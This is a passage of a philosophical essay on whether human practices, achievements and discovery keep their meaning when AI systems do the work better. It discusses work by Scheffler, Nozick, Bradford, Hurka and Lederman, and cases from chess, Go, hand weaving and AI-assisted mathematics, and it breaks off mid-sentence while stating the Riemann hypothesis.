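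People who regret the end of humanity may regret different losses. Someone who is sorry that humanity would never complete its scientific theory of the universe could be content for sufficiently able machines to finish it. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear. He would need to know whether the machines had friends and a sense of humor.

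A smaller group thinks a world without people would be better than this one. David Benatar, its best-known member, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, though he opposes killing anyone to end humanity. Replacement would satisfy him only if the heirs could not suffer. Danaher has Benatar in mind when he suggests sparing artificial offspring pain, hunger and the process of dying. Conscious heirs spared all of these could still suffer from disappointment or loneliness.

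### Agents that die and agents that copy themselves

*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) treats death as a source of human culture as well as a harm. Old people die and take their skills with them, while the young are born knowing nothing. Liu argues that people cope with this through teaching, inheritance and tradition, but machines that can copy themselves don't have the problem.

To test the idea, Liu simulated populations of simple learning agents that tried to match a hidden string of ones and zeros, gradually improving their guesses. Skill could stay inside an agent or go into a shared record of limited size, which newcomers could read. The populations differed only in what happened when an agent died. In the copying population, a successor received all of the dead agent's skill. In the mortal population, that skill was lost, and the successor began with only what it could read in the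 record. In a control population, every successor started from nothing.

Agents in the copying and mortal populations became almost equally good at the task, scoring about 0.93 and 0.92. Liu then gave only the shared record to complete beginners. Those with the mortal population's record scored about 0.93, while those with the copying population's record scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

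The gap is wide, but the design largely guarantees it. Agents that copied themselves had no need to record anything in the model, so the beginners had nothing to read. Liu acknowledges this and ran a second version in which agents could evolve the habit of recording what they knew, at some disadvantage to themselves. They mostly did not, even when death destroyed their skills. Recording gave a weak advantage at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. The experiments suggest that a mortal population needs a shared record for its skills to last, but not that mortality is enough to produce one.

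Liu also compared the simulated families with real ones, measuring how closely a child's status followed a parent's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Line of descent | Correlation in status |
|---|---|
| Simulated agents that copy themselves | About 1.0 |
| Chinese elites, Tang dynasty | 0.55 |
| European nobility | 0.39 |
| Chinese elites, Qing dynasty | 0.08 |
| Mathematicians and their doctoral students | 0.05 |

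As Liu increased the share of deaths that destroyed skill, the simulated figure fell into the human range. Many things besides death affect real families, including marriage and inheritance law, and Liu presents the match only as consistent with the theory. The simulation does clearly illustrate how copying would affect a practice, since the best line of carpenters would stay the best forever and no outsider would surprise them.

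Liu calls machine succession "anti-natal", drawing on Hannah Arendt's idea that every birth brings someone who can begin something new. A new model starts with what its predecessor accumulated, so on Liu's account machines replace one another without anything like birth. A newcomer's ignorance is useful because people who must learn everything again also have a chance to change it. Children, for example, ask why a rule exists when adults have stopped wondering.

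The claim fits some machines better than others. Developers often train a new language model from random starting values on a vast body of text that people wrote, so the model begins without knowledge and learns from a shared record, much as Liu's mortal beginners did. But it lacks a long apprenticeship among older members who can see its mistakes, and once trained, it can run as a million identical copies.

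Lavazza and Vilaça suggest programming artificial successors to die, partly so that they would have to build new ones. Liu would answer that a death somebody can reverse from a backup is not the same as ours. In another simulation, agents watched others die and leave records behind. All of them learned the pattern equally well, but agents that could not escape their own loss made the sacrifice needed to leave something for a successor at a rate of about 0.95, compared with 0.05 for agents that could escape it by copying themselves. These were very simple learners in a game that Liu designed, so the result is weak evidence of what a sophisticated AI system would do for those who came after it.

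### What an heir would need in order to take part

An heir to a participation project has to do more than keep up its output. MacIntyre's account of practices and Scheffler's account of valuing together suggest four requirements:

- **Caring about the standards.** A tenor in the Rhymney choir minds singing flat even if nobody hears it.
- **Being able to fail by them.** He can sing badly, and the other singers can tell him why.
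- **Being able to revise them.** He can argue that the choir should sing the hymn more slowly, and sometimes he wins.
- **Being recognised by earlier members.** The others regard him as one of the choir.

Being able to fail is the requirement that AI systems come closest to meeting. They write proofs with gaps that a mathematician can point out. A faulty thermostat also gets things wrong, but it is simply broken, whereas an AI system that understands the criticism and repairs its proof looks more like a weak student. A sceptic could still say that the failure matters only to us, because nothing is at stake for the system. The dispute is then about whether the system cares.

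An AI system can state the belief and act on the reasons that Scheffler's account of valuing requires, but whether it has the feelings the account also requires is as uncertain as whether it is conscious. Developers train such systems with rewards, but that does not settle what the systems care about now. MacIntyre's child, who plays chess for sweets, is supposed to come to love the game eventually, and a trained system keeps doing its task after the rewards stop.

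Its behaviour may not settle the matter either. Liu had a language model play a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. When the model knew which round was the last, it betrayed its partner near the end in most cases, as textbook theory predicts. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, the effect disappeared entirely. The model had apparently recognised a famous game and followed the script. An AI could similarly say everything a devoted cellist would say about Bach without being devoted to the music. People follow scripts too, though, and the test covered only one model and three runs.

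The power to revise standards creates a problem for anyone designing an heir. Lavazza and Vilaça want to select their successors' dispositions in advance, so that the best of humanity survives. The more firmly designers fix those dispositions, the less able the heirs are to change a practice, and on MacIntyre's account people extend a living practice as they take part in it. But heirs with complete freedom might abandon the practice. Human parents face a milder form of this choice, because they can't fix a child's values beforehand and usually live long enough to argue with the child about them.

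If AI took over the work while people lived on, a choir or a congregation could decide for itself whether to admit a machine, as rabbis once considered whether to count a golem in a prayer quorum. If AI replaced people, the last of them would have to decide beforehand and trust the heirs to deserve recognition. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to people that human bodies carry on. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive without a good reason why such kinship should matter. A participation project can supply one, since members of a village choir may reasonably want their own grandchildren in it. They could also be wrong to turn someone away, as communities often have been, so a refusal would not prove that a machine could never belong.

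The heirs would also have to recognise the earlier members. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler argues that people want to leave traces that express who they were, and that these traces need later beings who respond to them. If humanity died out, the survival of other species would be only a weak replacement, because a rhinoceros cannot respond to anything in particular about the people who saved it. An AI system that read a dead philosopher's book and found a mistake in it would do much better. But Altshuler draws on Parfit's idea that a person partly survives through effects on later experiences, and an AI without experiences could not give the philosopher that kind of survival, however well it understood the book.

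## The view that it matters to do it oneself

Suppose a novelist dies with her last book unfinished, an AI system completes it exactly as she would have done, and plenty of young people go on writing novels. She could still reasonably have regretted not finishing the book herself. Her aim was a personal achievement, which fits neither of the two main kinds of project. Groups can have such aims too, as when a village turns down a hall from the council because it wants to build its own.

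### The result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, an extract from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks what people value when they want to do something themselves. He imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that something must matter to us besides how our lives feel.

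He then adds two machines to provide what the tank lacks. Someone floating in a tank is not brave, kind or witty, so a transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. The person in the tank also makes no difference to the world, so a result machine produces any result that she would have produced and supplies her contribution to any joint activity.

A novelist with all three of Nozick's machines would have the feeling of writing, a writer's character and the finished book. The book would be the same as her own, so if she still refused the machines, it would be because she wanted to do the writing herself. Nozick was most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

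People also refuse things out of habit or distrust, so the novelist's refusal does not prove that the writing has value. She would probably let the machine do her tax return, and if it could cure her sick neighbour, she would be wrong to insist on nursing him back to health herself.

Philosophers are now arguing about which parts of their own work are like the tax return, where only the result matters. A 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports complains about colleagues who ask whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was found, so long as it worked. That is a fair question about cancer, but someone who asked the result machine for all the conclusions she would have reached about free will would have a list of opinions without having thought about any of them.

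### Difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement*, which she summarises in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), works out in detail what is valuable about doing such things oneself. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, but not for most people. Winning at chess also counts, unlike winning the lottery. The competence requirement excludes people who are hopelessly confused about what they are doing, but it leaves room for luck, which played a part in the development of penicillin.

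The product of an achievement can be worthless. Standing on top of a mountain, for example, has no value in itself. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Value of Achievements* that even when the product is a cure for cancer, it does not account for all of the achievement's value. She argued that the rest comes from using two capacities she considers characteristically human, the will in doing difficult work and reason in doing it competently.

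If difficulty is good in itself, it seems that people have a reason to wash their clothes with a washboard. Bradford accepts that this would be an achievement, and points out that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. They don't use washboards because they have more valuable achievements to spend their time on. A poet whose best work comes quickly and without struggle is a harder case. Her poems would be difficult for almost anyone else to write, but that does not show that she exercised her own will. Effort is therefore probably only one of the things that make achievements good.

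On Bradford's account, AI cannot make achievement impossible just by being better at something. Even if a system can prove a theorem in a minute, proving it yourself would still take you a year. But an employer who can get the proof from the system has little reason to pay you to spend a year on it.

### A researcher's shrinking share

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for a part of working life where people can no longer achieve what they used to. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out the four features by which they judge achievements: the value of the output, the person's causal contribution to it, the effort and sacrifice it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three.

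In *Games and the Good*, a two-part debate with Tasioulas about the value of games, Thomas Hurka offers a rough way to measure the value of achieving goals. He gives each goal a person achieves one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth seven units. Seven goals are worth 17 units if one final goal depends on two intermediate goals, and each of those depends on two basic ones.

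Suppose a doctoral student wants to explain why curlews, which nest on the ground, are failing to raise chicks on a particular moor. To do that she has to learn what destroys the eggs and what kills the chicks. For the eggs, she must find the nests and identify the predators on film. For the chicks, she must track them with radio tags and measure the supply of insects they eat. An AI system then takes over her tasks a few at a time:

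| What the AI system does | What the student still does | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All seven goals | 17 |
| Identifies the predators on film | Six goals | 14 |
| Also finds the nests | Five goals | 11 |
| Also tracks the chicks and measures the insects | Works out what happens to eggs and chicks, then explains the decline | 5 |
| Also works out what happens to eggs and chicks | Puts the two findings together | 1 |

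By the fourth row she has handed over only the four most basic tasks, but she has lost 12 of her 17 units. Each basic task counts once for itself and once for each of the two goals above it, so she loses three units with each one she hands over. Hurka did not design the model for this purpose, and he calls it artificial. He also suggests giving little value to achievements built only from repetitive steps, so she might lose much less than three units by handing over a thousand hours of camera footage.

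Danaher and Nyholm's features support the same conclusion. Her causal contribution shrinks at every step, and her effort falls from three summers on a wet moor to a few weeks at a desk. But the explanation is as valuable as ever, and the curlews may benefit if it comes two years early, so as a result project her research is going better than before.

She may also get less credit while facing just as much blame. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes how people who publish AI-assisted work bear full responsibility for it, while the public and institutions credit some of the good parts to the system. If the curlew explanation turns out to be wrong, the student who only put two findings together will have to answer for all seven steps.

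Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm conflate the weak claim that automation opens some gaps with the strong claim that it leaves fewer chances for achievement at work overall. The strong claim requires the further premise that automation removes more such chances than it creates. The student might use the summers she saved to compare five moors, and four new tasks as demanding and as connected as the old ones would bring her back to 17 units. Scripter uses the terms "achievement spread" and "achievement swaps" for ways automation can add to achievement at work.

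This is a good reply as long as she can find demanding tasks that the system does not do better. If AI took over the work completely, there would be no such tasks, and an employer would also give the AI each new task she thought of.

The student could also keep the hard work but lose control of it, if the system told her which nest to visit and when. Danaher and Nyholm worry about "order-following" jobs like this, such as picking goods in an Amazon warehouse. Scripter thinks such jobs create an autonomy gap but not an achievement gap. That seems right for the student, because her days on the moor would be as difficult as ever.

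### Discovery in a world of plenty

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what people would lose if everything went well and AI did all the work and met everyone's needs. He describes the fits of dread he has had about this since ChatGPT was released.

He first considers discovery. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and despaired at getting there "without the reward of priority". Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen, and the same is true of ideas. If machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer devote their lives to making them, however rich they are. A pessimist who thinks discovery is good in itself will conclude that no amount of wealth could make up for the loss.

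Lederman grew up with this ideal and has come to reject it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think that Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering. Lederman concludes that discovery matters for what it brings, such as joy to the discoverer, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

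But the alien in Lederman's example only deprives Fleming of being first. He still found penicillin himself, knowing nothing of the alien. A better test would have him read about penicillin in the alien's notebook and then save just as many patients. Many people would admire him for saving them but would no longer call him the discoverer of penicillin, and he might well feel that he had missed something. *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, an essay by the young mathematician kirwinhampshire, treats discovery as vital to the experience of doing mathematics. Lederman's example shows only that being first is unimportant, so it does not refute this view.

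Lederman's second candidate is service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and toil, and his engineer replies that there was "something great in humility". Lederman agrees that service, unlike discovery, is good in itself, so a world where no one's work is needed would have lost something valuable.

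Lederman does not think the loss would outweigh the gains. Most work is worse than professors imagine. In 2021, the post "Lying Flat is Justice" by Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, spread among exhausted young Chinese. Lederman also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease and need because it took away your chance to be a hero.

That leaves grief, which he compares to how people mourn the loss of dialects in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's family lives. The dialects have words for every phase of the chestnut, and every hundred yards of the path from the village of Sellero to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. Their grandparents mourn this but do not want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

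Lederman expects the next generation to manage well without needed work, and suspects that he is an out-of-date model himself. The wish to do things oneself may therefore be partly a habit of ambitious professionals that their grandchildren will drop. But he also describes a loss that does not depend on his upbringing. He understands enough of today's science and art to feel that he has a small part in a joint effort, and he could no longer feel this if AI systems' work became as incomprehensible to people as ours is to cockroaches. A child born into such a world might never miss that feeling, but she would still be unable to join in the search for knowledge.

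### Choosing the hard way

One reply is that people can choose difficulty when nobody requires it. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest means, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the players accept the rules because the game isn't possible without them.

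Hurka illustrates the last condition with a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. He is not playing a game, since he would gladly use a harvester. If someone gave him one and he kept using his scythe because he preferred it, he would be playing a game, although his movements would be the same. In this sense, a takeover by AI could turn much of human work into games without changing how anybody does it.

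Suits thought that would not be bad. In his Utopia machines supply everything, and people take up work again for its own sake. One character builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Another does science although the answers to every question are already on file, much as people who enjoy crosswords solve them without looking at the answers.

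Hurka gives two reasons why such lives could be good. Like Bradford, he thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, and he adds that loving something for the quality that makes it good is a further good. A carpenter who enjoys cutting a joint because it is difficult has both goods. Unlike Suits, Hurka does not treat games as the supreme good, and in an article for general readers he lists pleasure, understanding and love alongside achievement (Hurka 2019). Tasioulas argues in the same debate that the main good in games is play, not achievement. That would make the reply easier still, because people can play without achieving much.

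Nick Bostrom tests this view in a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where people have almost no practical reason to do anything for themselves. They would not even need to exercise, because a drug could keep them just as fit. Lederman is struck by Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up raising their own children, because a robot would teach the children better and never lose its temper. Lederman is unsure about this, because a child's wants are often small and the value of helping each other might matter more than having a robot do it better.

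Bostrom thinks that people in this world could still adopt goals defined to include their own effort. A machine can put a golf ball in the hole, but a woman who wants to play a round of golf has to swing the club herself. The result machine is useless to her, because it could deliver every result of her round except her having played it.

### Whether it can be as serious

Hurka concedes that something would be missing from Suits's Utopia. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who spends his life trying to save Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life's work has gone better than if the city had been destroyed, even if he dies before finding out. People in Utopia could practise medicine as a game, doing everything that doctors do today. But if anyone could cure the patients by pressing a button, the players would not have the good of curing them. Hurka similarly thinks we should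 admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, because winning at chess does not free people as Mandela's work did.

The loss is not a reason to reject the button, as with the fishermen whose village no longer needs their catch. Hurka recalls G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no pain, and so could not contain compassion for real pain.

Scripter reports a related worry from Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther about "striving gaps". They argue that full automation takes away the chance to form rational intentions to bring about valuable results at work. A doctor in Utopia can intend to perform an operation beautifully, but she cannot rationally intend to save the patient by it, because he will recover whatever she does.

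Suits seems to have felt the difficulty. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which his Utopians decide that a life of nothing but games is not worth living. So they persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, describes a future that "collapses in on itself almost as soon as it is imagined".

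The ban would make the carpenters' work necessary in one sense, because without machines somebody has to build the houses. But the work would be necessary only because people had banned the machines, and anyone who remembered the machines would know that. Homeless people would also have to wait longer for housing so that carpenters could feel useful.

Still, work can be serious without being needed. Nobody needed Scott to reach the South Pole, and he died on the journey. Lederman counts Scott's and Amundsen's expeditions among the "artificial projects" that Suits had in mind. So people in a world of plenty could be as committed as anyone today, and could risk as much. But they could not make anyone else better off by meeting a need that machines already met. Someone who mainly wanted to do something hard would have lost very little, but someone who became a nurse to be of use would have lost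 the point of the job.

### Successors whom nobody needs

Suppose autonomous boats and aircraft reach every sinking vessel before a fishing town's volunteer lifeboat crew can, and never lose a sailor. The crew still keeps its boat, trains every Sunday and has a waiting list of teenagers, so it is thriving as a participation project. But the volunteers will never rescue anyone again, and an old coxswain could fairly say that what he joined had ended, even though his granddaughter was at the helm. Human successors are not enough for him, because he wanted them to save people.

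*When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some people without a productive role would feel empty and inadequate even if the government gave them an income.

Members of some practices are less easily replaced than members of others. The lifeboat crew existed to help outsiders, who now have better help. A choir's tenors mainly help the other singers, who cannot sing in four parts without them. A congregation one short of a minyan has to find a person, at least while machines do not count toward one. In practices like the choir and the congregation, members need each other for as long as they want each other's company and not just each other's output.

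People can also want humanity, rather than themselves in particular, to do something. Many physicists would like to know what dark matter is, and an answer from an AI system would satisfy them. Others may want humans to find the answer. They may not live to see it, so they need human successors, as a choir does. Unlike a choir, they also need the question to stay open. An AI system could end their project by publishing the answer, even if every physicist kept their job, though the physicists could agree not to read it, as crossword solvers avoid looking at the solution.

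## Chess, Go and hand crafts: can a practice go on when machines do it better?

People still play chess, though computers play it better. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and today a free program on a phone can beat any grandmaster. Anyone can look up the best move, but the rules forbid that during a game, and most players would rather find a worse move themselves.

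### Chess since Deep Blue

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, publishes ratings for tournament players. Its list had 24,085 names in July 1997, two months after Kasparov lost, according to OlimpBase, an archive of old chess records. *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) gives 502,209 for the nearest current equivalent, the list for slow games. Online play has grown faster still. Chess.com had a million accounts in 2010, according to its *Chess Stats* page, and announced in early 2026 that it had 250 million (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026).

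| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Players on FIDE's list for slow games | 24,085 (July 1997) | 502,209 (2025) |
| Grandmasters | 524 (1993) | 1,730 to 1,800 (2025) |
| Average rating of the top 30 players | 2661 (1993) | 2747 (2025) |
| Chess.com accounts | 1 million (2010) | 250 million (early 2026) |

Most of these figures overstate the health of chess a little. In 1997 a man needed a rating above 2000, the level of a strong club player, to appear on FIDE's list, and FIDE has since lowered the minimum considerably. The list also includes people who have stopped playing. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* gives the number of active players as 297,286 in June 2026. Many Chess.com accounts are unused, and CVC, an investment firm that is buying into the company, reports 10 million daily users.

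The grandmaster count is harder to dismiss, because the title still requires a rating of 2500 and a run of strong tournament results. People keep it for life, but Friedel estimates that 700 to 1,000 holders are still active, more than the total number of grandmasters in 1993. On 17 February 2026, Chess.com members played 23,035,551 games, not counting those against programs, according to the company's *State of Chess* broadcast.

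Online play, the pandemic and a boom in India, which had two grandmasters in 1993 and now has at least 75, probably explain much of the growth, so it doesn't show that strong programs helped. But they clearly did not drive people away, and people still win large prizes. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 at the Esports World Cup in 2025. Hardly anyone watches the championships between programs, though the programs play at a level no human can reach.

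Players complain that chess has become more uniform because they all prepare with the same programs and learn the same recommended lines. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the differences in style between players. The survey measured impressions, and people tend to remember the players of their youth as more colourful, but the respondents know the games well.

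### Lee Sedol

Go players had less time to get used to the idea. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory, and the game has so many possible positions that many experts thought a program that could beat the best humans was years away. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He had also quarrelled for years with the body that runs professional Go in Korea, so AI may not have been the only reason. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he told The New York Times in 2024 that people used to feel awe at originality and that much of this had gone. It adds that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing.

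These are separate complaints. Being the best of all players, human or not, is a personal achievement, and AlphaGo put it out of reach. A young player today grows up knowing this and can aim to be the best human, as Carlsen did in chess. The complaint about originality is more serious for Go itself. Lee told MIT Technology Review that he had "learned Go as an art" and that copying moves from an answer key is not art, as quoted by the user towforce on a computer chess forum in reply to smatovic (2026). MacIntyre thinks people in a living practice develop it themselves. If every new idea in Go now came from a program, people could go on playing for centuries without doing so.

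### Seventy-one years of professional moves

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. It covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it rated best. The smaller the difference, the better the human decision. These estimates took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

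Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not found in earlier recorded games, and those moves became better. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore, which may in turn have improved their play.

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, thinks the same data show that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). The disagreement is partly about what should count as improvement. A professional who has memorised the opening a program rates highest will score well on that program's scale and will really have a better position, but may be no better than before at working out a position they have never seen.

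A later study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), looks at how complicated the games are. The researchers used the open-source program KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point on the board. They then repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas were affected together. When many of them are linked, a single move can change the situation all over the board. The researchers call this strategic tension.

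Tension in professional Go games was roughly flat from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. AlphaGo can't have started the rise, which began eight years before its match with Lee, though earlier and weaker programs may have contributed. Players do not seem to be simply copying how programs scatter their stones, because on several simple measures, such as the distance between consecutive moves, modern professionals have not moved closer to the tournament programs in the study. Professionals also make more mistakes as the fighting accumulates, while the programs' error rate stays low. So professionals now take on harder positions than their predecessors did and can't fully cope with them, which looks a good deal like MacIntyre's extension of human powers, with a machine as the stimulus.

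An increase in novel moves is still compatible with the complaint that play has become more uniform, which Cerioli and colleagues note that other researchers have found some evidence for. Shin and colleagues count a move as novel if nobody has played it before. If a hundred professionals learned the same new move from KataGo in the same month, Go could be both more novel and more uniform than it was in 1990.

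### The best pupil

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train by reproducing AI moves and no longer develop a style of their own. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to Yangcheng Evening News (2026), a newspaper in Guangzhou. His moves match the program's recommendation 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent, but he still plays a different move more than six times in ten.

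In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, losing the first and winning the other two. The Guangzhou newspaper described the match as a student's humble challenge to a teacher. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who values the handicap at about 18 points and thinks the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo dangerous in handicap games. In the second game KataGo steered into one of the most complicated corner sequences in Go. Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers he had learned from KataGo.

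That sounds like Lee's answer key, but Morse draws a different lesson from the programs. Players used to learn corner sequences as fixed patterns and follow them to the end. By studying AI games, they saw that either side can leave almost any sequence to play elsewhere if the rest of the board makes that worthwhile. Morse says people can copy AI patterns if they want to, but that it is more useful to learn when to abandon a pattern.

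Lee, now a professor, told an audience in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between the strongest players and the rest, because the strongest make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). His explanation is plausible, since a program like KataGo recommends a move and scores it without giving a reason. A champion can often work out the reason, but a weaker player may only be able to memorise the move.

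Lee sees some good in AI's effect on Go. According to Jang (2026) in South Korea's Financial News, he said in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they understand and learn from AI, and he compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth.

### Cloth that people needed

Unlike chess and Go, weaving supplied something people needed. In the 1820s Britain had roughly 240,000 hand weavers of cotton, and power looms were only starting to compete with them. By the early 1860s fewer than ten thousand were left. Wages had collapsed well before most weavers gave up, so many spent their last working years weaving longer hours for less money. Meanwhile cotton became cheap enough for poor families to own a change of clothes.

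Hand weaving survived, but people now do it for different reasons. In 1879 William Morris, the designer and socialist, set up a loom in his bedroom and taught himself tapestry weaving from an eighteenth-century French manual. He later trained young weavers at his works in Surrey. People could relearn a craft from records and surviving examples, as they may have done at Ise. But Morris knew he was making luxuries for rich customers.

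Harris Tweed, a woollen cloth from the Outer Hebrides of Scotland, survives with legal protection. A 1993 Act of Parliament reserves the name for cloth that islanders weave by hand at home, from wool dyed and spun on the islands. Mills may spin the yarn by machine, but a person has to power the loom, which they do by pedalling. Fewer than 200 people weave it. Most beginners learn from an experienced weaver, and the industry has had to recruit newcomers as older weavers retire.

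The rule that weavers must pedal their looms resembles what Bernard Suits called an unnecessary obstacle, except that weavers accept it to earn a living. An electric motor could drive the loom, but the cloth could not be sold under its name and would lose many of its buyers.

India has far more hand weavers. Its national handloom census counted about 6.5 million handloom workers in 1995, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20, including those who prepare the yarn. Most are women, and they usually learn at home from relatives. The law reserves certain kinds of cloth for handlooms. In the 2019–20 census, about two-thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then roughly $70. Some weavers are proud of what they make, and many would want their daughters to find other work. So a large number of practitioners is, by itself, weak evidence that a practice is doing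 well.

Furniture making has changed in the same way in rich countries. Factories make nearly all tables, while small workshops sell expensive ones to people who like to know who made them. A charity trains apprentices in fine furniture making at the Edward Barnsley Workshop in Hampshire, which dates from the 1920s. Many more people make furniture as a hobby and learn from evening classes, books and videos.

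### Chess players and weavers

Handweavers lost their buyers and their wages because power looms made a cheaper substitute for their cloth, whereas Deep Blue was no substitute for playing chess. Handweaving continued where there was some other reason for it, such as a protected name, rich customers, a lack of better jobs or the pleasure of doing it.

Machine superiority alone does not end a practice. Chess has more grandmasters than ever, and people still weave by hand more than a century after it stopped being necessary. But chess is a poor precedent for translation and illustration, because translators' and illustrators' customers mostly want a usable text or picture, as the weavers' customers wanted cloth. The history of cloth suggests that these practices would survive with far fewer people and a narrower purpose, probably about as well as tapestry did, and that would be little comfort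 to most of the people who do this work now.

The weavers' children could at least go into other trades, many of which grew up around the mills. If AI took over most kinds of work at about the same time, the next generation would not have that option.

### When the program is also the teacher, the judge and the opponent

Deep Blue only played chess. People still taught the game, ran the clubs, argued about the games and played as opponents. Power looms likewise did not train or judge handweavers. In chess and Go, programs have started to take on all of these roles, but too recently for the history of either game to show the effects.

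Teaching is changing fastest. KataGo doesn't explain its moves, which leaves human teachers plenty to do, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify superhuman moves in English. In the *State of Chess* broadcast, the grandmaster Vinay Bhat, who directs AI engineering at Chess.com, described plans for an AI coach that would follow members around the site, track their strengths and weaknesses, and encourage them. Such a coach would greatly help a child in a village with no chess club, but clubs in nearby towns might lose pupils to it.

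AI is already part of how Go is judged. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) analyses about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025. In recent broadcasts, a graph shows AI's estimate of each side's winning chances about 98 per cent of the time, but only 2.63 per cent of the commentators' sentences refer to AI or its estimates. Commentators increasingly give the numbers without mentioning that a program produced them. Kwak worries that viewers then lose a cue to question the source, though commentators may see no need to describe a graph that everyone can see.

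In Go, KataGo's evaluations are usually right, so they seldom mislead viewers, but the practice may lose the arguments that helped players work out their standards together. Professionals reviewing a game used to argue for hours about where it had turned, and KataGo now gives a verdict in seconds. Players can still argue about why a move was good, as Morse and Lantz do at length, but they no longer really decide whether it was good.

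Machines could matter most to chess as opponents. Bhat's team is also developing bots that play more like people, presumably with human-like mistakes. Chess has always needed a second person. With a good enough bot, a girl could learn the game from an AI coach, play ten thousand enjoyable games and become very strong without ever meeting another player. She would have the analytic skill and strategic imagination that MacIntyre hoped the child playing for sweets would discover. It is less clear that she would be taking part in a practice, which he defines as a cooperative activity, or that anyone would be her successor. The 23 million games that Chess.com counted in a day were all between people, so they are not evidence about that kind of chess.

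## Mathematics: is the point the answer or people's understanding?

Mathematics has something in common with both chess and weaving. Many mathematicians describe their work as play, but it also produces theorems that physicists, engineers and other mathematicians use. Nobody had to say which mattered more when the only way to get a theorem was for somebody to work it out. In 2026 AI systems began to produce theorems faster than people could read them.

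### The answers arrive

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October it released more than 700 manuscripts covering nearly 400 families of problems. De Toffoli and Duede call the sequence of breakthroughs "startling and dizzying" in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

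The biggest result came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers thin out. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) for the standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some fixed number C and every x from 2 upwards,

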